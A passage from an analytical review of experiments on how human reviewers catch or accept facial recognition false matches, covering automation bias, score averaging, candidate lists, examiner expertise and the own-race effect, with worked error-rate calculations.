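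Whether these results count against human review depends on which cases the reviewer sees. In these experiments, people saw the system's answers to every pair, and with the good systems more than 90% of the answers were right. An officer who checks every traveller at a border also sees mostly right answers, and so has more chances to reject a right answer than to correct a wrong one. A watch list reviewer sees only the alerts. In Grother's casino example, 35 of the 36 alerts in a week were false. Even if staff wrongly accepted 40% of these, they would spare 21 innocent visitors. So a reviewer who is less accurate than the software over all pairs can still prevent most of its false matches from doing harm.

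These experiments provide little evidence on the wrongful acceptance rate, because with the good systems each participant saw only one to four false matches.

### Trust and time pressure

Some people may use a system's answers better than others. In Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, 160 Americans judged 40 pairs of faces alone and 40 with a simulated system that was right 95% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 82.2% alone to 91.3% with the system. The 130 who said beforehand that they trusted the system to help improved by a median of 10 percentage points, compared with about 6 for the other 30.

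The people who trusted the system were also worse at catching its errors. It made two errors in 40 pairs, one false match and one false non-match. Those who trusted it judged an average of 1.06 of these two pairs correctly, compared with 1.33 for those who did not. Both groups got about 1.55 right when they saw such pairs without the system's answer. This exploratory result rests on a handful of pairs, but it suggests a difficult choice for employers. Training reviewers to trust an accurate system would raise their overall scores, but it would also make them approve more of its mistakes, and reviewers are redundant if they approve everything.

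Nearly half of the participants did as well as the system or better, and 15 of the 160 got every pair right with its help. People who scored at least 95% had usually been better than average on their own, so selecting reviewers by ability might work. Confirming this would take a longer test, since a few lucky guesses can produce a perfect score on 40 pairs. All three people who had perfect scores without help made mistakes once they could see the system's answers.

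On average, the participants expected to score 81.5% with the system's help, even though they had just read that it was right 95% of the time. Carragher and colleagues could not tell whether the participants expected to overrule the system or had ignored its stated accuracy.

Guards and shop staff may also have only a few seconds to decide. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. After the faces disappeared, people gave an answer, saw the answer of a simulated system that was right 92.3% of the time, and could then change their own. Their average accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%. The system helped most after the shortest viewing time, so final accuracy was almost as high after two seconds (77.6%) as after ten (79.8%).

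When the system was wrong, seeing its answer made people less accurate at every speed. They judged 44% fewer of these pairs correctly after two seconds and 31% fewer after ten. The difference between the speeds wasn't statistically significant, but the experiment had only two such pairs at each speed, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

Hua and colleagues also recorded how sure people were before they saw the system's answer. When people had only been guessing, they switched to the system's answer on 33% of pairs if it was wrong and 30% if it was right. When they had been definitely sure, they switched on 7% of pairs in both cases. People switched more often when they were unsure, but they seemed to have little sense of whether the system was right on a given pair.

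### A real system's answers, with few mismatches

In all of the experiments above, the researchers either invented the system's answers or added errors to them. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) used a real system's unaltered answers. It also made mismatches rare, as they are at a passport desk, where few travellers carry someone else's document. This matters because people who keep seeing matches come to expect them. In an earlier experiment that the paper cites, people missed nearly half of the mismatches when 10% of the pairs were mismatches, but only a quarter when 50% were.

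The new test had 160 pairs of male faces, of which 16 showed two different men. Its ethnic mix followed London's census, with 54% White, 14% Black, 21% Asian and 11% mixed or other. The participants, who all lived in London, rated each pair twice, first alone and then with the system's answer. The system got every pair right, and participants knew that its accuracy on similar tests was above 99.9%. In one experiment, 54 people saw its similarity score, rescaled so that the threshold was 0.5. In another, 56 people saw only "match" or "mismatch".

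Both groups became better at telling the faces apart, by about the same amount, but nobody reached the 100% accuracy they would have had by copying the system. People who saw only "match" or "mismatch" were more inclined to answer "same" than people who saw a score, and they missed more of the mismatches. People who saw a score became much more confident when it was far from the threshold, but their confidence changed little when it was close. The other group became equally confident about clear and borderline cases.

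Mueller and colleagues recommend showing reviewers the system's score. Carragher and Hancock found no benefit, but they recorded only "same" or "different" answers, so they may have missed changes in reviewers' confidence. The recommendation still needs a stronger test because Mueller and colleagues ran their two experiments one after the other and did not randomly assign people to them.

Most watch-list alerts may be false, and the rarity of true matches could have the opposite effect. Reviewers who keep seeing false alerts might become more inclined to answer "different", which would protect innocent passers-by but also let more listed people through.

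London's ethnic mix makes this test more realistic, but the test doesn't measure fairness. The system made no errors, so reviewers had no false matches to accept. There were also too few mismatches to compare groups, since 14% of 16 pairs is only about two pairs of Black men. The photographs would have complicated any comparison too, because the white faces belonged to Polish media personalities and the others came from modelling agencies' websites.

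### Hard pairs and inaccurate systems

Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo (2025), in *Human Response to Decision Support in Face Matching*, varied both the difficulty of the faces and the accuracy of the system. They divided 320 people from five European countries into 16 groups of 20. Each person judged 30 pairs of faces from either a normal or a hard set, and 24 of the pairs showed the same person twice. In most groups, people gave an answer, saw the system's suggestion and its score, and could then revise their answer. The researchers lowered a real system's accuracy by reversing its scores on some pairs.

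A system that was right 95% of the time raised reviewers' accuracy from 71% to 80% on normal pairs and from 58% to 65% on hard ones. A system that was right only 5% of the time lowered accuracy only from 64% to 61% on normal pairs, but from 54% to 38% on hard ones. People who judged normal pairs found the accurate system more useful than the inaccurate ones, but those who judged hard pairs rated all the systems about the same, because they had too little confidence in their own judgments to notice when a system was usually wrong.

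Some groups used a system whose accuracy changed during the test. When it started at 95% and then dropped to 50% and 5%, people with normal pairs were slightly less accurate than they had been alone (67% versus 71%). Telling people that the system had changed, without saying whether it had improved or worsened, almost eliminated this loss. With 20 people in each group, differences this small could be due to chance, but a notice after each software update would be easy for an operator to provide.

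Watch list reviewers can see wrong answers about as often as they would with a system that is right 5% of the time. In the casino, for example, only one alert in 36 was true. The experiment does not reproduce that situation, because both photos in most of its pairs showed the same person, so most of the system's errors were false non-matches. But it does suggest that people who find the faces hard to match may not notice how often the alerts are wrong.

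It also suggests that review could make outcomes less fair. If reviewers find one group's faces harder to compare, as the own-race effect implies, they may follow the system's false matches more often in that group. The experiments with masks are consistent with this, since people relied more on the label when they could see less of the face. But masks and hard pairs are only stand-ins for unfamiliar faces, and neither experiment tested the prediction directly.

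### Averaging independent judgements

In the experiments so far, people saw the system's answer and made the final decision. Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, instead propose having the person and the software judge each pair separately, then having a computer average their judgements. The person never sees the system's answer, so it cannot sway them, and they cannot overrule it.

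The person rates each pair from 1 (sure it is the same person) to 5 (sure it is two different people). The computer converts the software's similarity score to the same scale and takes the mean of the two ratings. Suppose the software's score converts to 1.4, a fairly confident match, while the person leans towards "different" and gives a 4. The mean is 2.7, below the midpoint of 3, so the answer is "same", although the person deciding alone would have answered "different". If the person is certain and gives a 5, the mean is 3.2 and the answer changes to "different". Averaging therefore lets the person overturn a confident score from the software only by disagreeing firmly.

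Phillips and colleagues tested this with existing ratings from 73 people, including 27 forensic face examiners and 32 students. The 84 pairs came from the same test that Carragher and Hancock used. They measured accuracy as the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen pair of the same person gets a more "same" rating than a randomly chosen pair of different people. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They calculated the benefit of averaging by comparing the result with the better of the two partners:

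benefit = AUC of the average − AUC of the better partner

The benefit was largest when the person and the software were about equally accurate, and it shrank steadily as the difference between them grew (a correlation of −0.90). Phillips and colleagues call this the proximal accuracy rule. It also held for pairs of people. On this test, the limit was a difference of 0.092. The software had an AUC of 0.947, so someone with an AUC of 0.855 could still improve on it, although they were clearly worse. Averaging in people below that level usually made the result worse than the software alone. The practical rule is:

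if the two AUCs differ by 0.092 or less, use the average; otherwise, use the software's answer

Applied to all 73 people, this rule gave a mean AUC of 0.969.

A simple model shows why a weaker partner can help. If two judges make unrelated errors of the same size, the sensitivity of their average is:

d′ of the average = (d′ of the first + d′ of the second) / √2

The combined d′ is higher than the better judge's own d′ as long as the weaker judge has at least 41% of it. Chance errors partly cancel out, which can make up for the weaker judge's lower ability. For software with an AUC of 0.947, the model predicts that adding a person's judgment helps only if the person's AUC is above about 0.75. The actual minimum was higher, probably partly because people and software tend to struggle with the same pairs. Carragher and Hancock found such a link between people's accuracy and the network's scores,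 although it was weaker for pairs of different people than for pairs of the same person.

This explains how averaging the reviewer's and the system's judgments can succeed where giving reviewers the final decision fails. Reviewers who make the final decision have to choose, for each pair, whether to trust themselves or the system, and the experiments suggest that they are poor judges of when the system is wrong. Averaging removes that choice, and an employer needs to know only how accurate each reviewer is overall, which a test can measure in advance.

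Phillips and colleagues chose the figure of 0.092 because it gave the best result for these 73 people with this software, so it is not a general standard. In a second test, people could be even further behind the software and still help. Better software also leaves less room for people to improve the result. The Surrey network got every pair on the same test right, so adding a person's ratings could not have improved its score. AUC summarises performance over all possible thresholds, whereas a watch list uses a very strict one, so a higher AUC does not guarantee fewer false matches there.

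It would also be hard in practice to keep the reviewer's judgment independent of the system's. A reviewer who receives only alerts knows what the system decided before looking at the faces. To hide this, the operator would have to mix in pairs that the system had rejected, which would give the reviewer more work. Carragher and Hancock, who also suggest averaging, add that reviewers would still need a way to flag an outrageous error.

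A single accuracy figure for each reviewer could also hide differences between groups. A reviewer might be accurate enough to help with faces of their own group but not with those of another. The rule would then need a separate figure for each group, but Phillips and colleagues set one limit for the whole test.

### The same influence can have unequal effects

Howard and colleagues report that labels shifted the criterion in much the same way for volunteers of different ages, genders and races. Because this result compares the people who judged the pictures, it does not show that reviewers treat different groups of faces equally. Even an identical shift can produce different numbers of wrongful acceptances for different groups of faces.

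For example, suppose a reviewer has a d′ of 2.5 for faces from group 1 and 1.5 for faces from group 2, and a "same" label moves the criterion for both groups from 0.27 to 0.05, the shift found in Howard and colleagues' experiment. The reviewer's wrongful acceptance rate rises from 6.4% to 9.7% in group 1 and from 15.4% to 21.2% in group 2. The gap between the groups grows from 9 to 11.5 percentage points, while the ratio falls slightly, from 2.4 to 2.2, and researchers who reported only the shift in criterion would miss both changes.

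The experiments with labelled pairs do not provide the rates needed for such a calculation. Howard et al. and Barragan et al. took eight of their 12 pairs from a British test that mostly shows young white adults, and the other four, all of African Americans, from an American collection. A difference in results between the two sets could come from the photographs as easily as from the faces. Other researchers have directly compared reviewers' accuracy across races, or put random scores on candidate lists.

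The false matches in these experiments were probably also easier to reject than the look-alikes that a real system produces. Barragan and colleagues note that none of their pairs would fool a modern commercial system, yet people accepted more than 20% of the simulated false matches. False non-matches may be easier to correct than false matches, because the cause is often something a person can see, such as a mask, an injury or a bad photograph. If so, a guard at a door has a better chance of correcting the system than a watch list reviewer. Barragan and colleagues recommend testing the two kinds of error separately.

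## Experiments with the look-alikes that real systems select

Researchers usually build a face matching test by looking for people who resemble each other among a few hundred photographs at most. Photographs of 100 people make only 4,950 pairs of different people, so they are very unlikely to include a resemblance that occurs once in a million pairs. A single search through a database of a million faces should turn up about one such look-alike. The false matches that reach a reviewer are therefore more alike than almost any two different people in an ordinary test, and Carragher and colleagues note that the average person already gets 10–30% of pairs wrong on ordinary tests.

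Barragan and colleagues predicted that false matches from a modern system with a strict threshold would be rare but much harder for people to detect. To test this, researchers have to let a system choose the faces.

### False matches from four commercial algorithms

Edakoth and colleagues ran four commercial algorithms on passport-style photographs of 2,087 people, after removing twins. Each algorithm compared about 2.2 million pairs of different people. To put the algorithms on a common scale, the researchers found the thresholds at which each one produces one false match in 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million comparisons. They then sorted the pairs by which of the three intervals between these thresholds the score fell into. They call this method Sampling by False Positive Rate Interval.

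A pair in the strictest interval counts as a match if the threshold allows one false match in 100,000 comparisons, but not if it allows only one in a million. With 2.2 million pairs, an algorithm should have about 2,000 pairs in the loosest interval, 200 in the middle one and 20 in the strictest. Edakoth and colleagues took the three highest-scoring pairs from each interval, with one substitution to avoid repeating a person. They added the three same-person pairs with the lowest similarity scores from the algorithm.

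The 801 reviewers had no training in comparing faces. Each judged the 12 pairs from one algorithm on a seven-point scale, and the researchers counted "not sure" as "different". Reviewers did not see the algorithm's answer, so automation bias could not affect the results. The table shows how they did on the false matches. The acceptance rate for the middle interval is calculated from the published d′ and c.

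| False match rate at the interval's two thresholds | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) | False matches wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1.81 | 0.46 | 8.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1.70 | 0.41 | about 10% |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 1.24 | 0.18 | 21% |

Barragan and colleagues' prediction held, but mainly in the strictest interval. Edakoth and colleagues compare these values with the second version of the Glasgow Face Matching Test, for which people chose the final pairs. Its d′ is between 1.64 and 1.75, so the look-alikes in the strictest interval were clearly harder to tell apart than the ones people had chosen.

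Edakoth and colleagues interpret the lower criterion (c) in the strictest interval as a weaker tendency to answer "different". I doubt that reviewers changed their standard, since the pairs came in random order and the reviewers didn't know which interval a pair belonged to. All three rows use the same answers to the same-person pairs, so a rise in wrongful acceptances automatically lowers both d′ and c.

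The paper also contains a misleading claim that detection rates "dropped by more than half" at the strictest setting. Reviewers' detection rate fell from 91.5% of false matches in the loosest interval to 79% in the strictest, while their miss rate more than doubled, from 8.5% to 21%.

This does not mean that an operator should loosen the threshold to make the reviewer's job easier. Multiplying the number of false matches in a million comparisons by the wrongful acceptance rate gives:

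threshold at 1 in 1,000: 1,000 false matches × 8.5% = 85 wrongful acceptances

threshold at 1 in 100,000: 10 false matches × 21% = about 2 wrongful acceptances

A false match is two and a half times as likely to get past the reviewer at the stricter threshold, but there are only a hundredth as many false matches, so fewer innocent people suffer the consequences. The looser threshold also lets through the harder pairs from the other two intervals, which adds about three to the 85.

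Some deployments need a stricter threshold than any in this experiment. In the casino example, Grother assumes one false match in a million comparisons, and Edakoth and colleagues had too few photographs to find enough false matches at that level. If casino staff accepted 21% of the 35 false alerts a week, they would wrongly act against about seven visitors a week. The real number would probably be higher, because the faces would be even more alike and the staff would know that the system had declared a match. If that knowledge influenced them as strongly as the "same" labels influenced people in Howard and colleagues' experiment, it alone would raise the 21% to about 28%.

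The reviewers were also poor at recognising true matches, accepting only 67% of the same-person pairs even though all the photographs were sharp and well lit. At that rate, reviewers checking watch-list alerts would dismiss a third of the correct ones. The study's design may explain some of these errors, because nine of the 12 pairs showed different people, and reviewers who noticed this may have leaned towards answering "different".

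The choice of algorithm also affected how many false matches reviewers accepted, even though all four algorithms missed at most about 1% of true matches at each threshold and would have looked equally good to a buyer. In the strictest interval, reviewers accepted about 17% of the false matches from two of the algorithms, 24% from another and 29% from the last, calculated from d′ and c. With the same number of false matches, staff using the last algorithm would wrongly stop about 1.7 times as many people as staff using either of the first two.

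However, three pairs per algorithm are too few to settle which product is easiest to supervise. One unusual pair could account for much of the difference between algorithms. About 200 people judged each algorithm's pairs, so the estimates are precise for those faces, but they are little help in predicting how people would judge the algorithm's next three false matches. In the strictest interval, all four algorithms together supplied only nine distinct pairs, because three pairs appeared in two sets.

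The reported results also don't show whether the wrongful acceptance rate rises equally for every group as the threshold becomes stricter. The 801 reviewers included 349 Black and 250 White people, but Edakoth and colleagues report no results by the race of the reviewer or of the faces. If the wrongful acceptance rate rises faster for one group, a stricter threshold could reduce that group's wrongful stops while increasing its disadvantage relative to other groups.

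### Candidate lists from a passport database

A reviewer with a candidate list has to compare the probe with several look-alikes at once. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) modelled a check by the Australian Passport Office, which searches existing passport photos for applicants who already hold a passport under another name. They used real application photos and commercial software that returned the eight most similar faces from a database of more than a million. In half of the lists, they replaced the lowest-ranked face with an earlier photo of the applicant. Reviewers had to pick out the applicant or answer that the applicant was not in the list.

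The eight best matches in a million are the top one in 125,000, so they come from about the same part of the score range as Edakoth and colleagues' strictest interval, although the software was much older.

In the first experiment, 36 students each judged 300 lists. They were right on 45% of the lists for adults, 41% for adolescents and 39% for children. In an earlier experiment that White and colleagues cite, people were right 70% of the time with sets of ten faces that researchers had assembled from a small collection. Ageing accounts for some of the difference, since the adults' two photos were almost ten years apart on average. But mistakes were about as common on lists that did not contain the applicant, and ageing cannot explain those. White and colleagues attribute them to the size of the database. Its size may also be why lists for Caucasian applicants, who were the majority in the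 database, were slightly harder than the rest.

An error rate for lists is not comparable with one for pairs. If reviewers judged each of eight faces separately and wrongly accepted 8% of them, they would pick a wrong person from about half of the lists that did not contain the right one:

1 − (1 − 0.08)⁸ = 0.49

So a reviewer who is fairly good at single comparisons can still do badly with a list. The calculation is only approximate, because real reviewers compare the candidates with one another, but it shows why the length of the list matters. *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition* (Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson, 2018) found that lists of 100 faces led to more false alarms and fewer correct identifications than shorter lists, among experienced reviewers as well as beginners. When reviewers found the right face, they usually found it quickly. After an unsuccessful search, they tended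 to guess. An agency that lengthens its lists to avoid missing anyone may therefore find fewer of the people it is looking for and wrongly accuse more people.

White and colleagues then tested 24 passport officers, seven specialist facial examiners and 48 untrained people, mostly students, on 180 candidate lists, with 18 seconds for each. The officers were right on 48.1% of the lists and the untrained group on 47.6%. The officers check an average of 60 lists a day at work and had been in the job for between two months and 26 years, but those with more experience did no better. One likely reason is a lack of feedback, since an officer who overlooks a fraudulent application may never hear about it.

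The examiners were right 69.1% of the time. They chose a wrong person less often than the other groups did, but overlooked the right one just as often. This lower rate of wrongful acceptance is the improvement that innocent people on a candidate list need. The study included only seven examiners, though, and can't separate the effect of their training from that of natural ability. Individual scores among the passport staff ranged from 20% to 85%, so White and colleagues recommend testing people's face matching ability before hiring them.

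The passport office would rarely see a list that contains the applicant. White and colleagues cite an estimate that one in 400 applications is fraudulent, whereas half of the lists in their experiment contained the applicant. As with watch list alerts, reviewers who rarely see a true match could be more reluctant to choose anyone.

### What expertise adds

In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023) gave White and colleagues' candidate lists to seven super-recognisers, people with an exceptional natural ability to identify faces. They scored 76%, well above the students, but the difference from the trained examiners' 69% could be due to chance.

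On another test, super-recognisers did very well with only two seconds per pair. Examiners did no better than students at that speed and outperformed them only at 30 seconds, probably because examiners compare faces feature by feature. A guard at a stadium gate has no time for that method, so examiners' results may be a poor guide to what review can achieve there.

Towler and colleagues also used an official proficiency test for forensic laboratories, which contained 20 difficult pairs. Accuracy, measured by AUC (where 50% is guessing), was 91% for 16 examiners, 88% for 37 super-recognisers and 76% for 106 novices. Laboratories that submitted a joint answer reached 97%. On average, the examiners reported spending almost nine hours on the test, and the super-recognisers about one hour.

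Super-recognisers and examiners were similarly accurate, but their errors differed in a way that matters to anyone whom a system has falsely matched. Super-recognisers leaned strongly towards answering "same", and nearly a third of their errors were highly confident statements that two different people were the same person. Examiners made no such errors and answered "inconclusive" on 9% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for super-recognisers. Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, likewise found that super-recognisers' judgments clustered at high confidence while examiners used the whole scale.

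Towler and colleagues suggest using super-recognisers for quick screening, where someone can investigate further, and examiners where a mistake could change a person's life. This seems sensible, but a watch list doesn't fit either category well. Screening at a shop door has to be quick, and there may be no further investigation before staff throw someone out. Super-recognisers would miss few banned customers, but an employer who wants to protect innocent customers should measure their wrongful acceptance rate before hiring them.

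Examiners keep their advantage when one of the two faces is masked. *A Forensic Facial Examiner and Professional Team Advantage* (Noyes, 2025) reports that 61 examiners and 39 professional teams outperformed the control group on 20 such pairs.

Using two ordinary reviewers is a cheaper alternative to hiring experts. Phillips and colleagues analyzed ratings of 20 hard face pairs from 184 people, ranging from students to examiners. The average AUC was 0.80 for individuals and 0.87 when the researchers paired people at random and averaged their ratings. Choosing partners to get the best overall result raised it to 0.96, but the researchers chose them after seeing everyone's answers, so an employer could not quite repeat this.

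The EU rule for remote identification requires two people to each confirm a match. If two reviewers like those in Edakoth and colleagues' study judged independently, both would accept a false match from the strictest interval in 4% of cases (21% × 21%), but both would accept a true match in only 45% (67% × 67%). In practice, people find some of the same pairs difficult, so the second reviewer would catch fewer of the first one's mistakes than this calculation suggests.

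### Scores and criminal records next to the faces

Many systems show a similarity score with each candidate's face, and some also show the person's criminal record. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) tested whether this information changes how reviewers perceive the faces.

Stewart and Kukucka asked 149 Americans to identify the perpetrators of two robberies. For each robbery, people saw a surveillance picture of the suspect, along with pictures of three candidates whom a facial recognition program had supposedly found. Stewart and Kukucka had actually found the candidates by searching the web for similar pictures. They presumed that all the candidates were innocent, so the correct answer was "none of them" both times.

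In one task, the researchers randomly assigned the candidates scores of 98, 90 and 84. In the other, they randomly chose which candidate to describe as having previous convictions for similar crimes, which as having been in prison during the robbery, and which as a former member of the Coast Guard. People rated each candidate's similarity to the suspect from 1 to 7, then decided whether any of them was the perpetrator.

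| Information about the candidate | Average similarity rating | Share of wrong identifications |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Previous convictions for similar crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison at the time | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Served in the Coast Guard | 3.14 | 22.6% |

The scores changed how similar the faces looked to people but not whom they identified. Criminal records affected the similarity ratings less than the scores did, but they had a large effect on the identifications. Of the 148 people who did the second task, 84 identified someone, and about 43 of those chose the man with the convictions. They were about twice as likely to choose him as either of the other two, whichever face was shown with the convictions.

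The design does not support the conclusion that records sway reviewers and scores do not. All the faces in the task with scores were White, and all those in the task with records were Black. More than two-thirds of the participants were White, so they may have relied more on the extra information because they found the Black faces harder to compare, a possibility Stewart and Kukucka raise. Each task also had only one suspect. The candidate with a score of 98 always came first, so his higher ratings could partly reflect his position on the page.

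The participants were not very attentive either. Only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two mistakes when the researchers asked them about the information they had just seen. Some may have noticed that a candidate had been in prison without realising that this gave him an alibi.

Even so, the choice of faces probably did not exaggerate the results. Most of the candidates looked only moderately like the suspect, and the extra information could influence decisions more if the resemblance were closer. Yet 74% of the participants identified an innocent man in the task with scores, and 57% did so in the task with records. Police reviewers have more practice, but often little training. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2023 US government report, which found that only 5% of the FBI agents who used facial recognition had completed formal training in it.

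Showing criminal records could also make review less fair. If police have arrested one group more often, its members will more often appear on a candidate list with a record attached. A reviewer who treats a record as evidence of a match will then wrongly accept more of them, even if the reviewer is equally good at telling faces apart in each group.

Stewart and Kukucka recommend that reviewers judge the faces before seeing any scores or personal details, and that software shuffle the candidates. These changes would cost very little, but agencies would lose any useful information in the score unless they revealed it after the reviewer had recorded a first judgement. Revealing the score at that point would also leave a record of every change of mind.

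They also propose adding people who cannot be the suspect, such as someone who died before the crime. On an ordinary candidate list, an agency cannot tell a wrong choice from a right one without other evidence. Choosing one of the added faces is certainly a mistake, so the agency could use them to estimate its reviewers' error rate during normal work. The added faces would have to be as similar to the probe as the software's own candidates, or the estimate would be too low.

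### Whether people and software confuse the same faces

A reviewer can correct the system only by disagreeing with it. If people and software had trouble telling exactly the same faces apart, a human check would add little, however carefully the reviewer looked.

People and facial recognition software largely agree about how similar two faces look, over a broad range of faces. *The influence of face recognition ability and race* (Dobolyi, Greenspan and colleagues, 2026) compared several algorithms with 4,000 people. According to the University of Notre Dame's summary of the research, *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?*, people and software usually judged similarity the same way, and people who were better at recognising faces agreed with the software more. *Twin identification over viewpoint change* (2022) used a harder test, in which 87 people and a neural network compared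 pictures that included identical twins. Their similarity ratings were significantly correlated for six of the nine types of pair, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.63.

People and algorithms may agree about faces in general but disagree about the few pairs that a system wrongly matches. In Towler and colleagues' proficiency test, pairs of the same person that ten neural networks scored as more similar also tended to look more alike to people (an average correlation of 0.27). For pairs of different people, the correlation was −0.19, so pairs that the networks scored as more similar tended to look less alike to people. If this were generally true, reviewers would be well placed to catch false matches. However, the negative correlation comes from only seven pairs, and the larger set of false matches in Edakoth and colleagues' study suggests the opposite, because reviewers accepted more of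 the false matches that the algorithms had scored higher.

Almost any person would catch some of the mistakes that face recognition systems make. *Convolutional neural net face recognition works in non-human-like ways* (Hancock, Somai and Mileva, 2020) tested six commercial systems on pictures of faces altered to look like a different sex or race. The systems still matched many of the altered pictures to the originals, and the most accurate systems did so most often. On standard tests, however, people and systems tended to have trouble with the same pairs. The altered pictures show that software can match faces despite differences that are obvious to people, but because they began as photos of the same person, they don't show how often software confuses two real people who differ in those ways.

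The most encouraging result comes from *A Comparison of Human and Machine Learning Errors in Face Recognition*, by Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo. They collected 126 false matches from two open-source systems and had three people judge each one. The average of the three answers was wrong for only 4.8% of the false matches, or about six pairs. Participants were less sure about the false matches than about pairs the systems had judged correctly, and often answered "probably not" instead of "no".

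This result is compatible with the much worse 21% in Edakoth and colleagues' strictest interval. The open-source systems together got 6.5% of all pairs wrong, so many of their false matches would not have passed a strict commercial threshold. An average of three people is also more reliable than the single reviewer who usually handles an alert. The low error rate therefore applies to a panel correcting a weak system, and a single guard supervising a strict system would probably make more errors.

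Humans and machines make different errors, which also explains why combining their judgements can work so well. UNSW's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018) describes a test on which one examiner and the best algorithm achieved perfect accuracy together, though neither did alone. In Towler and colleagues' study, averages of human and network ratings were almost always more accurate than averages of two people or two networks. The networks had learned from similar pictures by similar methods, so they mostly made the same mistakes.

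A second algorithm can still help decide which cases a person should see. Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues found that people made more errors when both systems had failed than when only one had. In a simulation, sending the least certain 10% of pairs to people raised overall accuracy by about three percentage points, and prioritizing pairs on which the systems disagreed also made review more efficient. On a watch list, an operator could drop every alert that a second algorithm rejects. This would work much like a stricter threshold. The reviewer would see fewer false matches, but a larger share of them would be ones that people also get wrong.

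## Experiments that compare reviewers' accuracy across demographic groups

Reviewers make a system's group ratio worse if they wrongly accept a larger share of false matches in the groups that already get most of them. Researchers usually expect this because of the own-race effect, which psychologists have studied since the 1960s. Most of those experiments test memory, but a reviewer normally has both pictures on the screen.

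### From remembering faces to comparing them

In a typical memory experiment, people look at a series of faces and later try to pick them out from among new ones. *Investigating the other race effect* (2023) reports that Meissner and Brigham's 2001 review of 91 samples of participants found a small but consistent advantage for own-race faces. Participants correctly recognise more own-race faces. Havard, Richter and Thirkettle (2019), in *Effects of Changes in Background Colour*, note that participants also mistakenly recognise more other-race faces they have never seen. This second error, mistaking a stranger for someone familiar, is the closest parallel to accepting a false match.

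In 2011, Megreya, White and Burton found that British and Egyptian participants were both more accurate with faces from their own group, even when they could see both pictures while deciding. The British participants were especially likely to pick a wrong Egyptian face.

Later matching experiments gave less uniform results. In a 2021 experiment, Asian participants did better with own-race faces only when the two pictures showed the same person, and White participants did so only when the pictures showed different people. In another experiment, participants sorted photographs into piles, one for each person pictured. White participants made fewer mistakes with own-race faces, but East Asian participants did not. The East Asian participants were living in the UK, so they may have had enough practice with White faces to lose the own-race advantage.

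### Separating the reviewer from the face

Many experiments cannot measure the own-race effect because they tested only one group of participants. Havard and colleagues showed 22 White university staff a face for five seconds and, after a two-second gap, asked them to find it among ten faces. Staff were right on 68% of the trials with White faces and 56% of those with African American faces. When the person was not among the ten, they still chose someone 34% of the time for White faces and 48% for African American faces. These differences could come from the staff's lack of experience with African American faces or from the African American photographs being harder to match. Photographs can affect mistakes, since giving the ten faces slightly different shades of green background raised wrong choices from 39% to 43%.

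*Accuracy comparison across face recognition algorithms* (2019) therefore defines the own-race effect as an interaction between the race of the participant and the race of the face. With two groups, A and B, one can calculate it as:

own-race advantage = ½ × [(A judging A − A judging B) + (B judging B − B judging A)]

If group B's photographs are five percentage points easier, one difference shrinks by five points and the other grows by five, so the result does not change. It also does not change if one group of participants is better at the task overall.

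Two recent experiments have this design and use Black and White faces. *Investigating the other race effect* tested 100 White and 95 Black people in the UK on 40 pairs of photographs of unfamiliar foreign celebrities. *Constructing the Cross-race Triad Identity Matching (CRTIM) test* (Jeckeln and O'Toole, 2025) tested 34 African American and 34 Caucasian participants on sets of three pictures, two of the same person and one of somebody else. Participants had to find the odd one out, so guessing would be correct 33% of the time.

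| Experiment and measure | Participants | Own-race faces | Other-race faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Investigating the other race effect* (AUC) | White | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| *Investigating the other race effect* (AUC) | Black | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Jeckeln and O'Toole (share correct) | Caucasian | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Jeckeln and O'Toole (share correct) | African American | 0.74 | 0.71 |

The own-race advantage is 0.02 in the UK experiment and 0.03 in Jeckeln and O'Toole's. Both are statistically significant (p = 0.018 and p = 0.041) but small. Jeckeln and O'Toole apparently used the same 68 people to choose the sets and to measure the effect, so their result needs repeating with new participants.

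In the UK, only Black participants had an own-race advantage, so the researchers concluded that support for the effect was "partial". The advantage came mainly from pairs showing different people, which a watch list reviewer has to reject. The researchers suggest that the White participants may have had more contact with Black people than the Black participants had with White people. That would be surprising in a country where about 85% of people are White and 3.5% are Black. The researchers did not ask participants about their contact with other groups.

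An effect of this size would change outcomes only slightly. Under the standard signal detection model, a reviewer with a neutral criterion wrongly accepts about 21% of pairs of different people at an AUC of 0.87 and about 25% at 0.83. This difference would multiply the ratio between the groups' false match rates by about 1.2. The software's own ratios are often far larger, such as the 23-fold difference between West Africans and Eastern Europeans among the best systems in NIST's tests.

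The other-race effect may be stronger on the hard pairs that reviewers get at work. *The Influence of the Other-Race Effect on Susceptibility to Face Morphing Attacks* (2022) tested 60 East Asian and Caucasian participants on ordinary photographs and on morphs, which are computer blends of two people's faces that could let both people use the same passport. Participants were more accurate with faces of their own race on the morphs, but not on the ordinary pairs. Look-alikes from a strict system are also very similar to the person in the probe, so they could have the same effect. But a morph, unlike a look-alike, contains part of the person's real face, so this needs testing with real false matches.

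The pattern differs again in *Judging the perceptual similarity of own- and other-race faces*. African participants showed an own-race effect when the other-race faces were Caucasian, and Caucasian participants showed one when the other-race faces were Chinese, but Chinese participants showed none. A result for one pair of groups may therefore be weak evidence about another pair.

### When the database matters more than the reviewer

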